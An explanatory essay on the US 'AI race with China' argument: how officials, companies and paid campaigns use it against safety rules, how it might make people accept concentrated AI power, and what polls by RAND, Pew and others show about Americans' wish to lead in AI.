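# The "AI race" argument and public acceptance of concentrated AI power

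## What is the "AI race" argument, and how could it make people accept concentrated power?

The "AI race" argument is that a country should not restrain its own developers of artificial intelligence, because a rival country would then overtake it. Politicians and company executives use it against proposed safety laws. President Trump made a version of it in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A similar argument circulates in Beijing, with the United States as the rival. Most of the research on public opinion is American, though, so the rival it refers to is nearly always China.

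A race frame presents AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win. The race argument adds a conclusion about policy, which people can accept the frame without drawing. Oversight means binding outside checks on AI developers, such as testing, reporting, liability, licensing or antitrust enforcement, and doesn't include a company's voluntary promises. Concentrated AI power is control of the most capable AI by a few companies, or by a government working through them, with few outside checks. The worry is that people who hear the race frame will accept less oversight and more concentrated power than they otherwise would.

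### The argument as a chain

The argument has a few steps:

1. AI will decide which nations are powerful.
2. A rival is close behind.
3. Rules slow our developers down.
4. So rules help the rival.

The US government states the first step of the argument on the website for its *AI Action Plan*: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", made the next two steps in June 2026, when he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

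The argument's strength depends on the size of the lead. A country ten years ahead could regulate heavily and stay ahead, while a country six months ahead perhaps couldn't. But a short lead also weakens the argument, because a country that scraps its safety rules for a lead that soon disappears has given up more than it gained. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win. He rejects three assumptions behind it: that a lead won by speed will last, that rules burden developers heavily, and that the extra speed buys more security than the oversight would have. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

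Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, breaks the reasoning behind the last step into two claims: that if America regulates and China doesn't, America falls behind, and that the regulation achieves nothing because the same harms arise anyway. He answers that many rules deal with harm at home. Nobody thinks the United States should have waited for a Chinese Clean Air Act before cleaning its own air, or that AI companies should be free to commit fraud until China prosecutes it. He grants that a badly designed rule could backfire, for instance if a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks also held back AI defences against them. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Matt Reardon objected more sharply that the live debate concerns rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that those rules restrict exactly the work the race is about. That seems right, and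 it means the argument is much stronger against some kinds of oversight than against others.

### Three things people might accept

The chain of reasoning ends in a claim about rules. Going from that claim to accepting concentrated AI power takes further steps, and someone might agree with one of them and reject the rest.

The argument's direct conclusion is that developers should face lighter rules. Lighter rules remove outside checks, but they don't by themselves concentrate control of AI, since they could benefit a hundred small firms as easily as three large ones.

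To justify larger companies, the race argument needs the extra premise that only very big firms can keep up with the rival. The idea of a national champion, a large domestic company that a government protects or favours because it competes with foreign rivals, is older than the current AI boom. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which Abiri cites, Mark Zuckerberg described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. His point was about antitrust law, so someone could accept it and still want strict safety tests for whatever Facebook builds.

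Another form of concentrated power is a stronger government acting through companies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the recommendation as a sign of how influential the race narrative has become in the United States.

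Governments can also take control piecemeal. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they were unavailable for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the requirement came from an administration firmly opposed to AI regulation. He objects mainly to the lack of any trusted, standard process for weighing the security claim. A government that can shut off a company's main product without such a process has a lot of power over that company, with few checks on how it uses that power.

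These attitudes can conflict. A voter who distrusts Washington may like lighter rules but hate a government AI programme, while a voter who distrusts Silicon Valley may feel the reverse. So we can infer little from evidence that the race frame changes people's views on safety rules about whether it changes their views on antitrust or state control.

### Four ways the frame could work

The simplest mechanism is that the race argument convinces people there is a trade-off between safety and staying ahead. Someone who had never seen a downside to safety testing hears that it would let China catch up, believes it, and supports testing less. If this is what happens, burdensome rules should lose more support than light ones. For example, support should fall more for a year's wait for a licence than for a duty to report accidents. Most of the effect should also disappear under reciprocal limits,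 which bind rival countries as well as one's own.

People can identify with "our" companies without holding any belief about costs. In a race between nations, they see OpenAI and Google as their own side, and people rarely want stricter rules for their own side. If this is happening, they should feel more warmly toward the companies and be more tolerant of mergers and market dominance. The effect should be strongest among people who are strongly attached to their country, and it shouldn't extend to a foreign-owned developer, even one whose engineers all work in California.

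People who feel threatened may defer to whoever promises to protect them. International relations scholars call their theory of how leaders bring this about securitization. A political actor presents something as an existential threat and, according to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, gains the legitimacy to respond with extraordinary means. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* gives the audience an essential role in whether the attempt succeeds, and in AI policy, voters are a large part of that audience. Since people under threat tend to look to their government, deference might raise support for a state programme without helping large companies. It might even hurt a company that had fallen out with the government.

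The remaining mechanism is that the argument changes which goals people put first. Most people presumably want AI to be safe and also want their country to do well. A message about China reminds them of the second goal and makes it their priority, even though they have learned nothing new and like the companies no better than before. This effect should fade fairly quickly, and a reminder of accidents or lost jobs should cancel much of it.

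Any of these explanations could account for a drop in support for a safety law, and in real life they probably occur together. To separate them, researchers also have to ask what people think their country would lose by passing the law, how they feel about the companies, and how threatened they feel. If support drops because people expect such losses, better information or a treaty with China could reverse the drop, but neither would do much if the cause is loyalty to their own side.

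### The opposite hypothesis

A foreign threat may also make people want more of some kinds of oversight. If national power depends on AI and the rival is close, the theft of a leading model would be a disaster, and a developer with sloppy security would put the whole country at risk.

Much of the American debate already follows this reasoning. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) traced much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended stronger defences, penalties for illicit extraction and lasting rules. *The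 Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), by a student writer, goes further and argues for a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and sanctions on Chinese laboratories, on the ground that these would give the United States time to develop its own models safely.

Only some of these measures are oversight. Requiring a licence to provide models to foreigners is oversight because it binds domestic developers, but sanctioning a laboratory in Hangzhou is not, however popular it may be with voters.

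Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. Someone who hears about the race might want more guards at the data centre and fewer inspectors in the lab. If a pollster asked them a single question about "regulating AI", the two shifts could cancel out and look like no change. Researchers therefore need to ask about specific rules, and to separate rules against theft from rules against harm to the public.

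### A change of emphasis and a change of wording

A framing effect is a change in stated opinion that comes from which considerations a message or question stresses. One speaker discussing a Ku Klux Klan rally, for example, may stress free speech, while another stresses public safety. Political scientists also use the term for the effect of stating the same fact in different words, such as 95% employment or 5% unemployment. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) calls the first kind emphasis framing and the second equivalency framing.

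The race argument is an emphasis frame, meaning that it draws attention to one relevant consideration among several. "AI is a race with China" and "AI could help someone build a weapon" are different considerations, and a sensible person might lean one way after thinking about the first and another way after thinking about the second. By contrast, "America is six months ahead of China in AI" and "China is six months behind America in AI" mean the same thing, so anyone whose view of safety testing changed between those two sentences would hold that view on arbitrary grounds. Because the race frame raises a relevant consideration, a shift in opinion after hearing it isn't proof that people are confused or have been tricked. It is harder to say how far opinions shaped by the race frame can give a policy democratic legitimacy, its standing as one that citizens have authorised or could accept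 through a fair process.

Unlike the textbook pair, a senator's message about the race usually includes factual claims as well (the lead is six months, testing takes a year), and listeners may respond to the claims, the emphasis or both. Druckman also notes that some researchers study how a frame changes the considerations behind an opinion, with little attention to the opinion itself. After a race message, people might favour outside testing as much as before, but now as a way of catching spies, and measuring only the overall level of support would not reveal that change.

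### What different surveys can show

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require an outside laboratory to test every powerful AI model before release, delaying each release by two months. The figures that follow are invented.

An ordinary poll measures how many people support something, at one moment and in one wording. If 70% of 1,000 adults say they favour the bill, the poll doesn't measure what they would give up for it or show whether they had thought about it beforehand. Earlier questions can also frame later ones. In an old American example that Druckman recounts, pollsters asked whether the country should admit Communist newspaper reporters. When they first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, people had a norm of evenhandedness in mind by the time they reached the other question. Similarly, a poll that opens with ten questions about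 China frames the later question about testing in terms of a race, even if that question never mentions China.

Now the pollster asks which matters more, outside testing or staying ahead of China, and 55% choose testing. This is a forced-choice question, meaning respondents must pick one of the two goals. It gives a rough idea of people's priorities when the goals conflict, but it also implies that they do conflict and gives no option to anyone who thinks the country can have both. The 15-point difference between this result and the bill's 70% support doesn't show how much support the race argument took away, because the two questions measure different things.

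In a re-ask design, the pollster puts the same question to the same people before and after an argument, without a comparison group. For example, support for testing might fall from 70% to 60% after everyone hears that testing would let China catch up. The argument may well have caused the drop, but some people will have guessed what the pollster was looking for, and others may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Without a group that answered twice and heard nothing in between, nobody can tell how much of the ten-point drop the argument caused.

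A survey experiment deals with that problem by showing randomly chosen groups different texts, so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts. Here 500 people read a paragraph about the race and another 500 read a neutral paragraph about AI. Support for the bill is 64% in the first group and 70% in the second. Chance alone produces some gap between any two groups. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5.8 points, so a six-point gap is only just distinguishable from zero. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect of three points.

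The comparison text matters as well. If the paragraph about the race with China also includes the claim that testing is slow and expensive, that claim alone might explain the whole effect. To find out, the experimenter would need a third group that read only about the expense. This kind of experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasts until election day or persists after people hear the opposing argument.

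In a conjoint experiment, people judge policy packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. Respondents might choose between two versions of the bill that differ in who runs the tests, how long they take and whether China has agreed to the same rule. Thousands of such choices might show that China's agreement makes people 8 points more likely to pick a package, and that a longer delay makes them 5 points less likely. That is good evidence of what people care about in a rule, but it doesn't show whether a majority wants the rule at all, since respondents usually have to pick one package or the other. It also doesn't measure the effect of hearing the race argument, unless the researchers show the argument to a random half of the respondents beforehand. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, pairs a conjoint experiment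 with a plain question on whether AI requires regulation, so it measures both the level of support and how much the details matter.

Even a good experiment has trouble measuring how much the argument about a race with China affects opinion, because many respondents, including those in the comparison group, will have heard it before the survey. The experiment then measures the effect of hearing it once more, which could be close to zero even if years of hearing it had changed opinion a lot.

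## Who says AI is a race against China, and what do they use the argument for?

The race argument has circulated in the United States since about 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The American technology and defence industries noticed the plan immediately, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they used it. The article is openly critical of the industry, and its publisher has ties to the story through its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that shaped American policy on China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

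### From Beijing's plan to the White House's

Mark Zuckerberg made early use of the argument to oppose regulation at home in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition. Defence suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI wanted contracts more than lighter rules, and they cited China when they pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion.

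For the next few years Washington used the argument mainly to hold China back. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. These controls limited what American firms could sell abroad but didn't loosen the rules on what they could build at home. A year later Biden issued an executive order on AI safety.

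President Trump also described AI as a race, but used the argument to justify deregulation. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and proposes to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster and discourage states from regulating AI.

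State laws matter because Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI statute. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's version offered states a share of $500 million in federal money if they stopped enforcing such rules for ten years. The committee titled its fact sheet *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. Congress enacted neither version. A House Republican and a House Democrat tried again in June 2026 with a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,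 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), that result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

The argument was most prominent in September 2026, when Trump used it to answer AI executives who wanted the industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei said one company acting alone would not be enough, and that he asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the alarm "a hoax". In June he had signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. Even so, neither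 he nor his allies rejected every rule. Superville and Tang quote him as saying "we can put guardrails", and House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", provided that the country kept its edge over China.

Trump also called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Each claim persuades its home audience, though the two contradict each other.

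### In the news and in the Senate

Researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019, and found that a growing number described AI as a competition. As a share of all articles on AI, though, these descriptions peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. The researchers counted rivalry between companies and competition for talent as well as arms races between states, which helps explain the early peak. Most writers used the idea only to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change in policy came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The search ended three years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is weak evidence of how often people see AI described as a race now.

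*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One of its three main themes is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and interests. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned them against adopting regulations like China's. He used China as an example of bad government, so his point would hold even if China were ten years behind.

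Leach argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators then took them up. She supports this with selected quotations and gives no counts, so her study can't establish how common the theme was or who started it. She also says the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but about half of the 21 witnesses listed in her appendix worked in it at the time.

### Paying to spread the argument

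Since 2025 the industry has also paid to put the argument in front of voters, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). At its launch the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Andreessen Horowitz has given the network $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife have given $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Its super PACs spent $37.6 million on 50 races in the 2026 elections. They supported candidates from both parties and spent $8.2 million opposing one New York Democrat, Alexander Bores.

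Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, the network's Republican arm ran an advertisement that praised a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, for supporting technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Viewers would have heard about the rivalry with China without learning which industry had paid for the advertisement or what it wanted from Congress.

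The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, works on issues instead of candidates and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it started with an eight-figure advertising budget and that its main aim was federal rather than state rules. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign's message, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), was that America should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment.

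In spring 2026 the nonprofit also hired social media influencers. Wired broke the story, which IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* retells. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, marketing agencies encouraged them to say that Chinese progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security, and allegedly offered thousands of dollars per video. Suggested scripts had them mention the need to stay ahead of China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because the focus on China made them uncomfortable. Some posts were labelled as advertising but didn't always make clear who was paying.

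This matters for the research in later sections because someone who heard the argument from a parenting influencer last spring may not remember it as a political message, and no survey question about "AI advertising" will capture that exposure.

Other groups run similar campaigns. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, started a $100 million campaign to promote the president's AI agenda, including his opposition to state safety laws and his aim of surpassing China, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. Supporters of regulation also have funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future's donors have given considerably more.

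### The same frame, used to argue for rules

People who want more oversight also use the race argument. When Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer launched a plan for AI legislation in 2023, he warned that China's rulers might overtake America and write the rules for AI. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic endorsed American dominance in AI and asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system. According to Abiri, Anthropic also urged the government in that submission to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, so the company used the race to argue for both oversight and deregulation.

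In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the administration uses the rivalry with China to justify some AI testing. The plan directs a centre in the Commerce Department to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. These tests do not constrain American developers, although the same staff and methods could presumably be used to test American models.

The industry disagrees most clearly about export controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which wants to sell its chips to China, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. All of them say they want America to win, so if a poll finds strong public support for "winning the AI race", politicians can't infer from it which of these policies voters want.

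### How close is China?

The claim that a rival is close behind is well supported. The shrinking gap that Abiri reports comes from Stanford's *AI Index*, which draws on a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Exam-style tests showed the same trend. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. These tests probably understate the American lead, because once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores can't differ by much.

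Those figures are also nearly two years old. More recent estimates of the gap are still in months, but they come from people with a stake in the answer. Sacks estimated six to nine months while arguing for lighter regulation, and Anthropic gave its warning while asking for export controls.

The reasons China stays close to America in AI matter as much as the size of the gap. Abiri points to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. Its full development costs were probably much higher. Anthropic and the House Homeland Security Committee put more weight on Chinese firms copying American models' answers. If they are right, faster American progress would also give China better models to copy, and protecting those models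 would do more to preserve America's lead than cutting safety tests.

### Is Beijing in the same race?

Americans who talk about the race often mean a race to artificial general intelligence. Transformer finds little sign that the Chinese government is competing in it. The government's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, is about using AI across the economy and never mentions general intelligence or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does say that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI, but that is cautious language by Beijing's standards. The state also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national programme would require.

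Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build advanced AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground" in AI's core technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build general intelligence. Abiri also cautions that the Chinese leadership deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and revised rules. A government could start a secret programme or take over what a private company had built.

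The critics' point about general intelligence weakens the claim that the first country to reach it will dominate for good, an argument that influenced the Biden administration and that Amodei has made in his essays. It weakens the Trump administration's case much less. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's advisers, has called the idea of imminent general intelligence a distraction, and Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. China does compete for customers and for military uses of AI, but falling behind for six months in the contest for customers would be a commercial setback and would hardly threaten national survival.

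### Do safety rules slow developers down?

Abiri argues that well-designed rules slow companies down only a little and sometimes speed them up. He rejects the belief that rules slow companies down a lot, which he confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. Most of his evidence comes from industries other than AI. Britain's financial regulator let new firms test products under supervision, and they reached the market 40% faster than firms going through its ordinary process. Congress began reforming American drug approval in 1992, and the median review time for a new drug then fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9.

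The drug example shows that a regulator with enough staff and firm deadlines can work much faster than one without them, but Abiri needs to show more than that. If Sacks is right about the American lead, a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the lead itself. Abiri presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI-specific regulation, but the investors were discussing what would help the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

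China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's assessment. After regulators standardised the paperwork, most leading models got through in weeks, and by March 2025 officials had registered 346 services. American developers are therefore competing with companies that also face rules, though China's rules deal largely with political content and would not satisfy someone worried about bioweapons. Baidu's wait also suggests that the first companies under a new regime bear most of the delay.

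A rule that delays a model's release need not delay research, because a company waiting for approval can go on training its next model. The government could presumably use the finished model for military purposes in the meantime. A limit on training itself would slow a developer in the way that people who make the race argument fear. Neither Abiri nor the companies he quotes measure how many weeks either kind of rule would delay a leading American developer.

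### The best case for the argument, and the reply

The best case for the race argument is that a small lead in AI could grow, and this case doesn't require every rule to be harmful. If AI systems come to do much of the research that improves AI, a country six months ahead might soon be two years ahead. A comfortable lead would also let a country be careful at the most dangerous stage, when a country level with its rival would feel unable to wait. Trump made a crude version of this point when he suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that if America alone paused, it would hand power to adversaries who don't share its values. He has not abandoned that view, since the slowdown he now wants includes talks with China.

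Defenders also argue that regulation can itself concentrate power. Vice President JD Vance has said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already on top, and Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company helps write rules its smaller rivals can't afford. The concern is reasonable, because the Dodd-Frank rules were hard on small banks. But legislators can spare nearly all small firms by limiting a rule to the most powerful models, as California's did in SB 1047. And the president of OpenAI, one of the companies already on top, is among the largest donors to the campaign against state rules.

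Abiri replies to the security case that the dangers will outlast the lead. A government that makes the "Regulation Sacrifice" plans to "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that the rival will have the same capabilities within months, as will criminals and terrorists, while the country that hurried will have no system for screening orders of synthetic DNA or testing models for help with cyberattacks. The rival's government, reasoning the same way, will have dropped its own safeguards, which is the "mutually assured deregulation" of Abiri's title. A participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of the American *Action Plan* had made life very hard for people in China who argue for guardrails.

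His evidence can't show whether a lead could grow, because he measured the gap while people still did most of the research. If leads do compound, a few months could matter a lot, and a rule that halted training in one country alone would be a serious risk. But a system that can improve itself that quickly also most needs testing before anyone relies on it. And the risk of a one-country halt is no reason to drop rules that delay work by only days, such as a duty to report accidents or protect a model from theft.

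In its one argument that doesn't depend on China, the Senate Commerce Committee says that every American deserves a voice in shaping AI and that no single state should set the rules for the whole country. That is a fair objection to California writing national policy, but it supports a federal law. Under the plan the committee was defending, a state that took the money would have stopped enforcing its own rules for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them.

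## How much do Americans want their country to lead in AI?

Politicians who use the race argument assume that voters want their country to lead in AI. Most Americans do, but it is less clear how many want it strongly. The higher estimate comes from *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the research institute RAND in spring 2025. In that survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10.

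The lower estimate comes from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

### Why the two figures differ

Much of the gap comes from the different cutoffs the two organisations used. RAND asked people to rate importance from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Its 72% includes people who chose 6, just one step above the midpoint, so it includes some quite mild views. Pew's 43% leaves out everyone who answered "somewhat important", which was the most common answer at 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). Someone who would give leadership a 6 would probably also call it somewhat important,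 and would then count towards the 72% but not the 43%.

RAND's figure falls to about 56% if we count only ratings of 8 to 10. In the published table, those ratings are in the rows labelled 9 to 11, because the labels mistakenly run from 1 to 11 while the scale runs from 0 to 10. Adding up the rows labelled 8 to 10 gives about 28% and leaves out the people who answered 10, the most enthusiastic group.

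| RAND rating | Share | Pew Research Center answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | Extremely important | 22% |
| 8 to 10 | 56% | Extremely or very important | 43% |
| 6 to 10 | 72% | At least somewhat important | 77% |

These pairings are rough, since an 8 may not mean the same as "very important". With the loosest cut-off the gap disappears, and Pew's figure is slightly higher. With stricter cut-offs a gap of 13 to 15 points remains, which is too large to explain by chance in samples of this size.

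The scales probably account for some of the difference between the Pew and RAND results. Pew labeled every answer, while RAND labeled only the two ends of its scale. Many people with a firm opinion choose the end of a scale when they have no labels to help them grade that opinion. In RAND's survey, 37% of respondents chose 10 and only 7% chose 9.

The wording differed too. Pew asked how important leadership was, "if at all", which makes it easier to say it isn't important. The top of RAND's scale mentioned the national interest, which may have encouraged patriotic answers. RAND also asked about leading in the development *and use* of AI, while Pew asked only about developing it. A person might care much more about whether American hospitals and factories use AI well than about which country develops it.

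More than a year passed between the two surveys, and opinion may have changed. RAND did its survey a few months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, when Chinese AI was unusually prominent in the news. Americans have since become less keen on AI in general. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll by the London consultancy Public First, in which net sentiment about AI in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. People who like AI less may well care less about leading in it. But neither RAND nor Pew has published results for the same question from two different years, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is a real decline.

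A third survey's result is close to those the other two give under loose cut-offs. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79% of adults told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. So roughly three-quarters of Americans attach at least some importance to leading, and somewhere around half feel strongly about it. A politician who cites the three-quarters figure as evidence of strong feeling is exaggerating.

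### Who wants to lead

The level of support differed between the two surveys, but in both, men cared more about US leadership in AI than women did, older people more than younger people, and more educated people more than less educated people.

Views differ most by age. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of people under 30. The under-30s were the only group Pew reports in which more people called leadership unimportant (36%) than extremely or very important. A single survey can't show whether younger people will care more as they get older or whether their generation will keep caring less.

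Party matters almost as much. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% called leadership extremely or very important, against 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The difference is mostly one of degree, since another 35% of Democrats called leadership somewhat important, bringing the Democratic total to about seven in ten. A Politico poll from September 2026 showed a similar pattern. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that many respondents, especially Trump's voters, wanted to keep a lead over other countries.

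Republicans may support US leadership in AI more strongly because they worry more about China, or because they trust a president who keeps telling them that AI is a race. Pew's figures fit both explanations, but in the second case some of the support comes from hearing the race argument itself.

### Opportunity or fear of China?

RAND also asked people how worried they would be if China became the world leader in AI. In response, 38% rated their concern at 10, and 72% at 6 or more. These answers look almost identical to those about American leadership, so the two questions may be different ways of asking the same thing.

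Among people of the same sex, education and age, those who said they were more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars rated American leadership as more important. They were not clearly more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, and that they worry about China because they see it as a competitor in general.

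The first half of that inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. People who are excited about AI probably try it more and so become familiar with it, in which case excitement explains both answers. RAND also didn't control for party, which is correlated with wanting the US to lead.

The second half is weaker, because the result shows that knowing more about AI doesn't go with more worry about China, but not where the worry comes from. To learn that, the researchers would have needed to compare people who like China with people who don't. Some evidence also suggests Americans are wary of China about AI in particular. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens in May, 39% said American companies should share medical research with Chinese companies, but only 10% said the same about AI research. General rivalry can't explain that difference.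 In the same survey, more people wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

Even so, RAND is probably right that wanting to lead and fearing China are separate attitudes. A person can want America to lead because they hope for new medicines and well-paid jobs, and they would want this just as much if the nearest competitor were an ally such as Canada. The race argument may have little effect on such a person, since it relies on the rival being dangerous. So the share of Americans who want to lead is a poor guide to the share who would give up safety rules out of fear of China.

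### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Many Americans don't think their country leads in AI, although people who make the race argument usually warn that it could lose its lead. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. American officials and companies say the United States is ahead.

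In Public First's 2026 poll, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading in AI, 24% said China was, and 25% didn't know, according to Futurism. The Next Web reports that the poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in 11 of those countries put China first, and Americans were among the few who put their own side first.

The questions' wording may explain more of the gap between the two polls than their answer options do. Public First asked about "capability and innovation", which might bring to mind famous American companies, while Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Pew also let people answer "about equally advanced", while Public First's three reported answers add up to 100% without that option. Removing it should raise both countries' shares, so it doesn't seem to explain why China's share was 12 points lower in Public First's poll.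 The two organisations may also have reached different kinds of people.

YouGov asked people to rate each country's AI research separately. For both countries, 48% said the research was better than average or the best in the world, although twice as many called American research the best (12% against 6%). When Gallup asked in 2025 how the United States was doing compared with other countries, 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 12% said it was moving ahead, according to Vigers and Lall.

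These results are so scattered that most Americans probably have no settled view on who is ahead. Between a quarter and a third of respondents in these polls said they didn't know, and many of the others were presumably guessing. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that just 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

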